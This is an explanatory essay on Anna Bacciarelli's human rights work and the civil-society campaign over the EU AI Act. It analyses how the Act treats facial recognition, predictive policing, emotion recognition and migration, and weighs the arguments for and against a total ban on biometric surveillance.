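# Anna Bacciarelli and the human-rights case on the EU AI Act

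## The EU AI Act and Bacciarelli's place in the debate

Anna Bacciarelli is a London-based researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights. She started Amnesty International's AI research programme in 2016, and since 2022 she has worked at Human Rights Watch (HRW), where she now leads its global AI research. Between 2021 and 2024, both organisations campaigned over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). They did much of this through joint statements with other civil society groups. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, largely coordinated the coalition.

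Bacciarelli's work is relevant to the Act mainly because of facial recognition. Amnesty was calling for a ban on its use for surveillance before the law was proposed, and her research contributed to that call. The coalition later made such a ban one of its central demands. She did not speak for Amnesty on the Act. Its named spokesperson on the Act in 2023 and 2024 was Mher Hakobyan, its advocacy advisor on AI regulation, and by then Bacciarelli worked for HRW.

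### Her career

*Anna Bacciarelli*, her current Human Rights Watch (HRW) staff biography, gives the order of her posts. She ran digital projects and campaigns for British charities before joining Amnesty in 2016 as its first researcher on AI and "algorithmic accountability", the question of who is responsible for what automated systems do to people. She then managed AI grants at Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, and moved to HRW in 2022.

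In another version of that biography, Human Rights Watch goes further about her time at Amnesty and credits her with evidence and analysis that led Amnesty to call for a ban on facial recognition surveillance. This is good evidence that she contributed to the policy, but weaker evidence of how much of it was hers, because Human Rights Watch was describing its own employee and several people at Amnesty worked on the subject.

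One joint text from this period does carry Bacciarelli's name. The Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, was produced in 2018 by Amnesty and Access Now, a digital rights group. Its *Authors* list names five lead drafters: Bacciarelli and Joe Westby for Amnesty, and three people from Access Now. They wrote the original document and ran the drafting. About thirty participants, including staff of Facebook, the UN human rights office, EDRi and HRW, then edited parts of it at a one-day meeting in Toronto on 15 May 2018. Bacciarelli's role as a drafter is on record, although no particular sentence can be attributed to her. No comparable record exists for her in the joint statements on the AI Act.

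It is unclear when Bacciarelli left Amnesty, because HRW's biographies give no date. When Amnesty launched its Ban the Scan campaign against facial recognition in early 2021, it quoted a different AI researcher, Matt Mahmoudi, in *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*. She may have left before 2021, but Amnesty could also have employed two AI researchers at once.

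Human Rights Watch lists Bacciarelli as its senior AI researcher in her current biography and as a program manager in its technology and human rights division in an undated version. She also co-founded REAL ML, a network of researchers who document harm from algorithmic systems. The network held its first workshop in 2019. Code for Science and Society, the non-profit that became its fiscal sponsor, names Bacciarelli and Vidushi Marda as REAL ML's co-executive directors.

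### How the Act works

The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or toys must show that the product meets certain requirements before selling it, and the Act asks something similar of companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes. How much it asks depends on the tier into which a system falls:

- Prohibited practices are uses of AI that Article 5 bans, in some cases with exceptions. Certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour or character, belong here.
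- High-risk systems are legal, subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists them by area of use, including employment, education, policing and migration. A second group consists of AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
- Some systems, such as chatbots, carry duties of transparency: people must be able to know that they are dealing with AI.
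- All other systems face few obligations or none.

General-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT, have their own set of rules, which the legislators added during the negotiations.

Duties also differ between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which called deployers "users", put nearly all the duties on providers. The coalition objected that a provider cannot foresee everything a buyer will do with the product. It proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), in which the deployer assesses in writing, before first using a high-risk system, how the system may harm people's rights.

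The fiercest arguments were about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Real-time identification uses live footage, for example from a camera over a station entrance. Retrospective identification uses recorded footage, such as a video of last week's protest that police run through a face database. The distinction matters greatly in law because the Commission proposed to ban only real-time use by the police, with exceptions.

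In its first joint statement, in November 2021, the coalition also called the risk-based approach itself "dysfunctional", because a system's danger depends partly on where and how someone uses it, which legislators cannot settle in advance. The proposal's rigidity made this worse. The Commission could add new systems to the high-risk list, but only within eight fixed areas, and it had no procedure for adding to the list of bans. The signatories wanted both lists open to revision.

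Fixed categories do have advantages, though. A developer can look up which rules apply, and a regulator has less to argue about. The coalition itself came to rely on this argument. By July 2023, drafts were circulating that would let providers argue that their own product, although on the list, posed no significant risk. The coalition asked negotiators to restore the "clear, objective" classification in the Commission's original proposal. This was compatible with its earlier position, since a list can be both open to additions and binding on providers whose products are on it, but the coalition's emphasis had moved from improving the Commission's scheme to defending it.

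In 2021 the coalition also criticised the plans for setting standards and enforcing the rules. European standardisation bodies were to write the technical standards that would supply much of the detail of the high-risk rules. The coalition described these bodies as opaque private organisations dominated by industry. It wanted them confined to technical matters, with legislators deciding questions such as how to deal with bias. The Commission expected the national supervisory authorities to need between 1 and 25 full-time posts per member state, which the signatories thought plainly too few.

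### From proposal to law

Three institutions make a law of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each work out a position on the proposal. The three then meet in trilogues, closed negotiations on the final text, after which Parliament and Council must both approve the result. For the AI Act the main dates were these:

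- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 11 May 2023: Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties vote for wider bans and for impact assessments by deployers.
- 14 June 2023: the full Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reach a political deal.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament adopts the agreed text. The Council follows in May.
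- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions begin to apply.

In its votes of May and June 2023, the European Parliament settled its negotiating position on the AI Act. In *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023), EDRi called the committee vote "a massive win for our fundamental rights", although it regretted the lack of protection for migrants. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) described the amendments as a draft negotiating mandate. A ban that Parliament backed in June could still be narrowed or dropped by December, so headlines from that summer don't reliably show what the law now prohibits.

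The Act entered into force before all of its rules applied. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, has since changed and delayed parts of the Act.

Amnesty commented at several of these stages, each time through someone other than Bacciarelli. Rasha Abdul Rahim, then director of its technology programme, responded to the Commission's proposal in *EUROPE: Proposed legislation too weak to protect us from dangerous AI systems*. Before the plenary vote of June 2023, Hakobyan voiced concern in *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* that the plenary would undo what the committees had agreed. After the plenary instead backed the ban on facial recognition,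 Hakobyan welcomed the result in *EU: European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition* (2023) and urged negotiators to keep the ban in the final law and extend it to development, sale and export.

### The joint statements

The coalition published its first general statement on the Act on 30 November 2021, to guide Parliament and Council in amending the proposal. Amnesty International's copy of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) sets out nine goals, with detailed amendments under each. Besides bans, impact assessments and remedies, the groups asked for accessibility requirements for all AI systems and published data on the energy and other resources they use.

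Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, drafted the statement. Amnesty and HRW signed it but did not draft it. The text gives the number of signatories as 114, but the list beneath it has 120, the same total as in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Amnesty International's *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act*, a later joint letter to EU telecoms ministers, gives the number as 123. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

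An organisation that signs such a document commits to the text as a shared minimum. A footnote describes the statement as a "baseline agreement" and adds that some signatories hold positions "more specific and extensive" than the common one. HRW or Amnesty may therefore have wanted more than the demands in the statement, and the omission of a point does not show that either was indifferent to it.

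A signature proves much less about an individual employee. HRW signed in November 2021, before Bacciarelli worked there, so its signature cannot reflect her work for HRW. The Open Society European Policy Institute, the Brussels policy arm of the foundations where she worked between Amnesty and HRW, also signed. Every stage of her career since 2016 is therefore represented on the list, but whether she had any part in the statement is unknown.

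The second statement came out on 12 July 2023, when the trilogues were beginning. Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) announced that HRW had joined 149 other organisations in urging the negotiators to maintain and strengthen the human rights protections in the text. It is shorter and more combative than the 2021 statement. Its demands come under three headings: accountability and redress for the people affected, limits on surveillance by police, migration and security authorities, and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies. The groups were now responding to specific changes by the Council and Parliament, such as the Council's exemption for national security.

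The two employers had different roles this time. The full lists in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* include Amnesty among thirteen drafters and HRW only among the signatories. Bacciarelli was at HRW by then, so the statement is good evidence of what her employer wanted from the negotiations. She may well have had a say in HRW's decision to sign, but other organisations drafted the statement.

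The third document assesses the outcome. On 3 April 2024, after Parliament's vote but before the Council's, members of the coalition published *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis hosted by Amnesty International. They went through the July 2023 demands roughly in order, adding environmental impacts to the third group, and assessed how well the legislators had met each set. They worked from a text dated 6 March 2024 and warned that small changes might follow. Some of their references, such as one to an "Article 16 (ja)", therefore use a draft's numbering, and anyone checking their claims needs to consult the adopted Act.

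Unlike the two earlier statements, this assessment lists its contributors. The eleven come from groups including EDRi, Access Now, the European Disability Forum and AlgorithmWatch, and Hakobyan contributed for Amnesty. Neither Bacciarelli nor anyone else from HRW is listed. The contributors thank all the organisations in the coalition for their support, but this acknowledgement is too general to count as HRW's endorsement of each verdict, let alone Bacciarelli's.

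## What Bacciarelli herself has argued

The statements attributable to Bacciarelli come from one interview and several press quotations. They are mostly about whether governments should ban facial recognition surveillance and whether technology companies can regulate themselves, which are both broader questions than the AI Act.

### The 2020 call for a ban

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in the United States, Amnesty called on governments to outlaw facial recognition as a tool of mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. It wanted the ban to cover developing, making, selling and exporting the technology as well as using it. Human Rights Watch says Bacciarelli's research helped bring about this policy. Amnesty International USA's *Amnesty International Calls for Ban on the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains the reasoning.

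Part of its case was about discrimination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found higher rates of false matches for women and African Americans, especially African American women. Researchers at Georgetown University had warned that police watchlists contained far more Black faces than white ones, which would expose Black people to more matches even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

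The rest of the case would apply even if the software made no mistakes. Facial recognition surveillance collects sensitive data about everyone in view, without individual suspicion, and Amnesty considers such surveillance "never a proportionate interference" with privacy, expression, association and peaceful assembly. Many people feel able to join a protest because they are anonymous in the crowd, and more accurate matching would not restore that anonymity.

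The position paper does not mention Bacciarelli. Michael Kleinman, who directed Amnesty International USA's Silicon Valley Initiative, was the spokesperson in its *As global protests continue, facial recognition technology must be banned*.

### The interview of May 2023

Bacciarelli's fullest statement on regulation is *Pandora's Box*, an edited and condensed interview that Human Rights Watch published on 3 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. She argued against letting companies police themselves, because AI is "simply too powerful" and the possible harm to people's rights too serious. Her example was Google, whose published principles ruled out AI products whose purpose contravened human rights. She said that relying on companies to follow such principles puts too much trust in self-governance.

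Bacciarelli wanted lawmakers to turn the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into binding law, "not just for AI, but for all technology". The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, but they are not legally binding on companies. Under them, companies should identify, prevent and mitigate harm to human rights that they cause or contribute to, as well as harm linked to them through their suppliers and customers. Her demand was much broader than anything in the AI Act, which attaches most of its duties to particular kinds of system. A law based on the Guiding Principles would attach duties to companies, whatever they make.

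In the interview, Bacciarelli cited a *Time* magazine investigation into Sama, which labelled data for OpenAI and paid some of its workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour. A review of OpenAI's suppliers should reveal this, while a safety test of the finished chatbot would not. She also called for companies to show that they had dealt with human rights risks before releasing a product, and to open their training data, design values and content moderation to independent scrutiny.

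Bacciarelli mentioned the AI Act only briefly in the interview. She said that it had passed "an initial vote last week", with a proposal on copyright in generative AI, and that it remained to be seen whether this "goes far enough" to address the human rights concerns. She was probably referring to a provisional agreement among Parliament's political groups in late April, since the committee vote did not take place until 11 May, eight days after the interview appeared. Her remark therefore concerns an early draft, specifically its treatment of generative AI, and does not show what she thought of the final law or its rules on facial recognition.

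She already preferred binding rules before 2023. When the Toronto Declaration came out in 2018, she told Access Now that it was unique in setting out "tangible and actionable standards" under binding human rights law. According to Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019), some technology company representatives helped draft the declaration but would not endorse it publicly. One explanation Amnesty heard from the industry was that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable".

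The same article has evidence both for and against the view that voluntary principles work. Google's principles did not prevent Project Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China, and protests by employees and human rights groups seemed to do more to deter it. But Microsoft had turned down two potential facial recognition customers over human rights concerns. Amnesty complained that outsiders could rarely tell when companies had restrained themselves, because most did not report how their principles had affected any decision.

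### The joint call of September 2023

On 26 September 2023, about 180 organisations and individual experts called for an immediate stop to facial recognition surveillance in publicly accessible spaces and of people in migration or asylum contexts. EDRi and Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, coordinated the statement. It went further than Amnesty's 2020 call by addressing private companies as well as police and other authorities. It stayed open for signature, and EDRi (2023) later counted 198 signatories.

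Bacciarelli's clearest personal statement in favour of a ban on facial recognition surveillance is in Big Brother Watch's press release *180+ tech experts call for global stop to facial recognition surveillance* (2023), which accompanied Statewatch's *Global statement* (2023). Speaking for HRW, she described a technology that makes it possible to "surveil and profile people in real time on an unforeseen scale", and said that human rights experts around the world agreed that "the only solution is to urgently ban facial recognition surveillance". HRW signed the statement as an organisation, and Bacciarelli is not among the individual experts listed in it.

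Her claim of a consensus is somewhat stronger than the joint statement supports. The signatories agreed that the surveillance should stop, but gave a range of reasons. Some of these, such as incompatibility with human rights, would justify a permanent ban. Other reasons were that the technology lacked safeguards, a sufficient legal basis or a democratic mandate, all of which a parliament could in principle supply. Someone who signed only for these reasons might accept facial recognition under a good enough law. The signatories had also chosen to join a campaign, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts who did not join think.

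Three days later, on 29 September, Human Rights Watch published a dispatch on the joint call. It covered systems that scan, identify and profile people en masse, not face unlock on phones. Israel and the United Kingdom were planning widespread use of such systems, the dispatch said, while the latest draft of the EU's AI Act showed more commitment to a ban in public spaces. HRW argued that there was "no safe use-case for this technology on our streets or at our borders". That wording is HRW's, but Bacciarelli's own quotation from the same week supports the same policy.

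### Google's change of policy in 2025

The dispatch also argued that self-regulation "simply doesn't work", noting that at least one of the large technology companies that pledged in 2020 to pause sales of facial recognition for surveillance might be going back on its pledge. A clearer case came in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledges not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Bacciarelli said in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* that the decision showed why voluntary principles are "not an adequate substitute for regulation and binding law". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) makes almost the same statement, and OdishaBytes' *Google's Willingness To Develop AI For Weapons Raises Concerns* (2025) attributes several sentences from the Human Rights Watch article to her.

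Google replied that its 2018 principles needed updating because the technology had evolved, and that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". This may be a good reason for the change, but it doesn't answer Bacciarelli's objection that Google could make it alone. The old principles had some use, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged, because employees could cite them when they objected to a project. Legislators can weaken a law too, as the AI Omnibus shows, but a company cannot do so on its own. The AI Act would not have helped with weapons, however, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

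Bacciarelli's personal verdict on the final text of the Act is not documented in the sources used.

### The argument for a total ban

Bacciarelli's quotations state the conclusion more fully than the reasoning. Together, the texts from HRW, Amnesty and their partners supply an argument with three premises:

1. Facial recognition surveillance scans everyone who passes the camera, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. It is therefore mass surveillance.
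2. This burdens the rights to privacy, peaceful assembly, free expression and equality.
3. Safeguards cannot remove the burden.

The first two are in HRW's dispatch. The third comes from an open letter in which Amnesty International (2021), with more than 170 organisations, argued that no technical or legal safeguards could "ever fully eliminate the threat". They also rejected a moratorium because, they said, further investigation would only confirm that the technology was incompatible with human rights.

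These premises justify a total ban only if scanning everyone is never proportionate. Governments may restrict the rights to privacy, assembly and expression if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, so a burden that no safeguard removes could still be justified. Amnesty asserted in 2020 that scanning everyone is never proportionate, and this is the main point that governments and police dispute.

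The debate often focuses on accuracy, so it helps to separate the objections that depend on errors from those that do not. In an invented example, police scan 50,000 passers-by to find one suspect, using software that produces one false match per 5,000 faces. The software recognises the suspect as they walk past. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show what happens as the software improves.

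| False matches | False alerts | Correct alerts | People scanned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 5,000 faces | about 10 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1 per 50,000 faces | about 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 50,000 |

In the first row, the software is wrong about only 0.02% of faces, but about 91% of its alerts are false because it scans so many innocent people and only one suspect. Police and campaigners can therefore quote very different error rates for the same operation and both be right. Big Brother Watch's 2023 figure of over 89% was the share of UK police alerts that had been wrong, not the share of faces.

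The objection that innocent people get stopped or arrested is serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed. Better software clearly answers this objection, because a perfect matcher would not have suggested him.

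It answers the equality objection only in part. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 passers-by belong to a minority for whom the software makes one false match per 2,000 faces, against one per 8,000 for everyone else. Each group then gets five false alerts, although the minority is only a fifth of the crowd. With equal error rates, the minority would get two of the ten. Something like this may be happening in London, where 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025). If the number of false alerts was small, chance could account for some of the imbalance. Equal error rates would not address the other half of Amnesty's objection, because if Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, even a perfect matcher will reproduce that over-representation.

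The objections about privacy and protest apply even with perfect accuracy, since the last row of the table still includes 50,000 people. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, which Zalnieriute (2023) discusses, the authorities used facial recognition to convict a man who had held a solo demonstration without notifying them. Although they had identified the right person, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that they had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

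### The case for narrow exceptions

Defenders of the technology can accept most of this and still reject a total ban. Glukhin was a peaceful protester whose offence was failing to give notice, so the ruling does not settle what police may do about a kidnapping or an imminent attack. Suppose that in the invented example a judge authorises the scan for one afternoon, the watchlist contains only the kidnapper, and the system immediately deletes every face that doesn't match. The scan then intrudes only briefly on each passer-by and may save a child's life.

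The Metropolitan Police made a milder version of this argument in early 2020. According to ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights*, the force planned to use the cameras against serious crime, in specific areas and with a watchlist. It would put up signs announcing the cameras and would not store images of passers-by. Tony Porter and Nicole Benjamin Fink argued in Euronews in August 2023 that the EU should regulate police use of facial recognition, because a blanket ban would benefit only criminals.

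Even with a short watchlist, the cameras still have to scan everybody to find one person. That interferes with people's rights, but this alone doesn't make the interference disproportionate, and in the kidnapping case it probably isn't.

Two other answers seem stronger. First, people in a crowd cannot inspect the watchlist or check that the police have deleted their data, so someone who fears being identified at a protest has reason to stay away even if the police follow every rule. Second, exceptions tend to grow because the cameras and software are still there after the emergency. British experience gives the second answer some support. Byline Times' *Over 180 Rights Groups and Tech Experts Call for UK and Worldwide* (2023) reported that by September 2023 the Home Office was defending facial recognition as a way for businesses to manage shoplifting. In London alone, police cameras scanned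 more than 3 million people in a year, according to Big Brother Watch (2025). A stricter authorisation system than Britain's might have prevented this growth, which doesn't prove abuse.

The case for a total ban is therefore more convincing as a claim about rules than as a claim about every possible use. Someone can think the kidnapping search would be justified and still oppose an exception for it because they expect governments to stretch the exception. HRW's claim that there is "no safe use-case" goes further and is harder to defend. The EU's legislators accepted the risk that governments would stretch the exceptions. They adopted what EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) describes as an in-principle ban on live police use, with wide exceptions.

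## Biometric surveillance, policing and migration: the demands and the law

When the trilogues began in July 2023, Bacciarelli's employer, Human Rights Watch, and its partners asked the negotiators to ban most uses of AI that identify, profile or make predictions about people in policing and migration. The table compares these demands with Parliament's position of June 2023, the adopted Act and the verdict coalition members published through Amnesty International in April 2024. The demands are not Bacciarelli's own statements.

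| Practice | Demand, July 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act | Coalition's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time identification in public | Ban for everyone | Same | Article 5(1)(h): ban for police, with three exceptions | Partial ban that legitimises some uses |
| Retrospective identification in public | Ban for everyone | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Article 26(10): legal, with conditions | Harms "largely ignored" |
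| Predictive policing | Ban for individuals, groups and places | Ban, including predictions from location or past offences | Article 5(1)(d): ban if based solely on profiling or personality | Partial ban |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban for sensitive traits, and for any trait in public spaces | Ban for sensitive traits | Article 5(1)(g): ban for listed traits | Partial ban |
| Emotion recognition | Total ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Article 5(1)(f): ban in work and education | Partial ban that spares police and migration authorities |
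| Migration | Ban on risk profiles and on forecasts used to stop people | No ban, but forecasting high-risk | Annex III, point 7: profiles high-risk, forecasting not listed | Weak or absent rules |
| National security | No blanket exemption | No such exemption | Article 2(3): exempt | Significant loophole |

Parliament had been much closer to the coalition's position on facial recognition. Members from all seven of its political groups had agreed to a total ban on live identification in public, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). By November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

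The final ban is narrower than the demand in two further ways. It applies only to law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers is subject to data protection law but not to Article 5(1)(h). It also covers only the use of a system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) note that every other ban in Article 5 extends to putting a system on the market or into service. A European company can therefore still develop and sell live facial recognition, although Amnesty had wanted to stop both.

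### A robbery suspect at the station

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint, and the shop's camera records his face. The police think he has been using the main railway station.

They first want to look for him with live cameras. A station is a publicly accessible space, so Article 5(1)(h) forbids this unless an exception applies. One exception covers suspects, but only for offences listed in Annex II that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Annex II of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) includes "organised or armed robbery", so the exception covers this man, though it would not cover an unarmed thief working alone.

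The police also need a national law that permits the search, because the Act leaves each member state to decide whether to allow any of the exceptions. Without such a law they cannot search at all. With one, the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out what they must do:

- They complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, although in an emergency registration can follow later.
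- They obtain authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, which must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate and that its duration, area and targets are strictly limited.
- In an urgent case they may start without authorisation, but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they stop immediately and delete the data and results.
- They notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, and take no decision with adverse legal effects on the man based solely on the match.

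The coalition's demand would have ruled out this search whatever the safeguards.

The police then turn to yesterday's recordings. A recital to the Act, reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, treats footage as retrospective only after a "significant delay", so that police cannot avoid the rules on live use by waiting a few minutes. The recital does not specify how long the delay must be, but a day is probably enough, in which case Article 26(10) applies instead of Article 5.

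Under Article 26(10), whether the police need authorisation depends on what they already know. If they have a named suspect and want to trace his movements, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. A judge can grant it, but so can an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26 does not require that authority to be independent, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the police have only a face and run it through a database to get a name, they may not need authorisation, because the Act exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if it is based on verifiable facts about the crime.

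This exemption is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, because a search for an unknown person is the kind most likely to bring an innocent stranger into an investigation. Police tracing a known suspect at least have other reasons to suspect him. The exemption is presumably meant to save time, since investigators often need a name before they can proceed.

The coalition would have banned both versions of the search, while Parliament would have allowed them only for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval.

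The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed even the weaker rules to 2 December 2027. Police systems already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply if their design does not change significantly, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

Finally, the police want to catch the man at a border crossing. The Act's recitals exclude border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban on live identification doesn't apply at passport control. The European Commission gives live facial recognition at border crossings as an example of a high-risk system, which is legal if it meets the usual duties. The police still need a basis in EU or national law, but the Act doesn't require a judge to approve the individual search. Cameras in an airport's check-in hall and at its passport control can therefore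 fall under different rules.

The coalition's July demand would not clearly have prevented this search either, because its ban on identification was also limited to publicly accessible spaces and its migration demands dealt with profiling and forecasting. The joint call that HRW signed that September came closer to covering it, because it extended to people in migration and asylum contexts.

### Does the Act lower the threshold for retrospective searches?

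In its April 2024 assessment, the coalition complained that suspicion of any crime could justify a retrospective search, and called this a lower threshold than the one in existing data protection law. The first claim is right, because Article 26(10) refers to "a criminal offence" and sets no minimum sentence. Police could therefore search recordings for a suspected shoplifter.

The second half is misleading. Article 26(10) leaves the EU's data protection directive for police intact, including the directive's Article 10, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. A search that fails that test remains unlawful even if it meets the AI Act's conditions. Under another recital reprinted by DATUREX, retrospective searches should be targeted and should not be used to get around the ban on live searches. The coalition's worry makes more sense as a prediction that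 police might read Article 26(10) as permission and give the older directive less attention.

### The case for the compromise

Besides searches for suspects, the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification let police search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may also use it to respond to a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. A country that adopts the exceptions can therefore allow a search like the earlier one for the kidnapper, if a judge or independent authority finds the case strong enough. Member states can also refuse to adopt the exceptions or pass stricter laws.

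Amnesty rejected this reasoning throughout. When Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, Hakobyan said remote biometric identification could not be used in a way that respected human rights, so no fix, technical or otherwise, would make it acceptable. In December, after the political deal, Hakobyan regretted that Parliament had given in to pressure from the member states. In the same response, Amnesty acknowledged its opponents' argument about limited use and safeguards, but said its research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories had shown that no safeguards could prevent the harm.

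That research is good evidence of what facial recognition does under the rules in those places. It is weaker evidence about the EU's exceptions, since none of the three is subject to the Act. The defenders of the compromise have not shown that its safeguards work either. National authorities must report each year how many authorisations police requested and the results of those requests, and the Commission must publish aggregated figures. If judges approve nearly everything, Amnesty's position will look considerably stronger.

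The wording already gives some reason for concern, because a threat to life must be imminent but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable". A government could plausibly say that of a large city for months at a time. Whether this exception stays narrow will depend mostly on the authorities that approve its use.

The coalition also objected that the Act "paves the way to legalise" live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. The objection is partly fair, because the Act lists purposes for which governments can pass a law allowing its use, and they can present such a law as compliant with European standards. But the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use the technology, and it forbids uses that no specific EU ban covered before.

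Hungary shows why the line between live and recorded footage matters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine attendees. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence, so scanning the marchers live would break Article 5. If the police film the march and compare the faces later, Article 5(1)(h) doesn't apply. Article 26(10), which requires a link to crime or a missing person, had not yet begun to apply. The marchers would have to rely on data protection law and on human rights rulings such as *Glukhin*.

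In 2026, legislators amended Article 5 through the AI Omnibus, but only to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They left the surveillance provisions unchanged.

### Prediction, categorisation and emotion recognition

The ban on predictive policing in Article 5(1)(d) applies only if an assessment of the risk that someone will commit a crime is based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. A police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to the profile. To prevent this, the Commission's guidelines require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

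Under the guidelines the Commission published in February 2025, for example, police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A tool that marks children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal. The guidelines interpret a loosely worded ban fairly strictly, which is better for the people affected than the coalition's verdict might suggest. But they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "solely" means.

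Much of what the coalition wanted to ban remains legal. Police may use software to help assess a suspect whom objective facts already connect to a crime, and systems that estimate the risk of reoffending from more than a profile are classed as high-risk rather than banned. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission also excludes forecasts of crime in particular areas from the ban, unless police use the location data to profile a person.

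A forecast about a street does not mark any individual as a likely criminal, which is a reason to treat it differently from a forecast about a person. But police record more crime where they patrol more. If the software is trained on those records, police who follow its predictions will send more patrols to the same streets, and residents will face more stops whether or not they offend more. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that predictions from historical crime data can reinforce bias, though it is discussing predictions about people.

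The coalition's account of the law on biometric categorisation is partly wrong. In its April 2024 assessment, it described both categorisation and emotion recognition as prohibited in workplaces and schools but still available to police and migration authorities. Only the emotion recognition ban is limited to those settings. Article 5(1)(g), which makes no exception for migration authorities, prohibits anyone in any setting from sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

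The ban has a poorly drafted exception for the police. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, the last phrase could exempt all police categorisation, as the coalition feared. The Commission summarises the exception more narrowly, as one for labelling or filtering datasets, including in law enforcement. On that reading, police could sort a collection of images by skin colour to find a suspect who matches a description, but could not use cameras to guess the religion of passers-by. On either reading, the demand was broader than the ban, since it also covered other protected characteristics and behaviour detection in public spaces.

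The coalition's complaint is accurate for emotion recognition. The Act bars employers from using AI to infer whether staff are angry or bored, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows border guards to use it to judge whether a traveller is lying. The European Commission's example is a system that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses during an interview and gives the officer a credibility indicator. Such systems are high-risk but legal, as are similar tools for police.

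Niovi Vavoula argues in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) that legislators should have banned all emotion recognition, because facial expressions vary between cultures and do not reliably reveal what people feel. If so, the technology is no more reliable at a border than in an office. The Act's recitals justify the ban at work and in education partly by the imbalance of power there. But an asylum seeker has even less power over a border guard than an employee has over an employer, and a false reading can do the asylum seeker much more harm.

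### Migration

None of the coalition's migration bans reached the final text. Parliament had not adopted them either, and in June 2023 Amnesty International criticised Parliament for not banning discriminatory profiling and forecasts used to stop people from crossing borders. Annex III instead lists four kinds of migration systems as high-risk: polygraphs and similar tools, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people.

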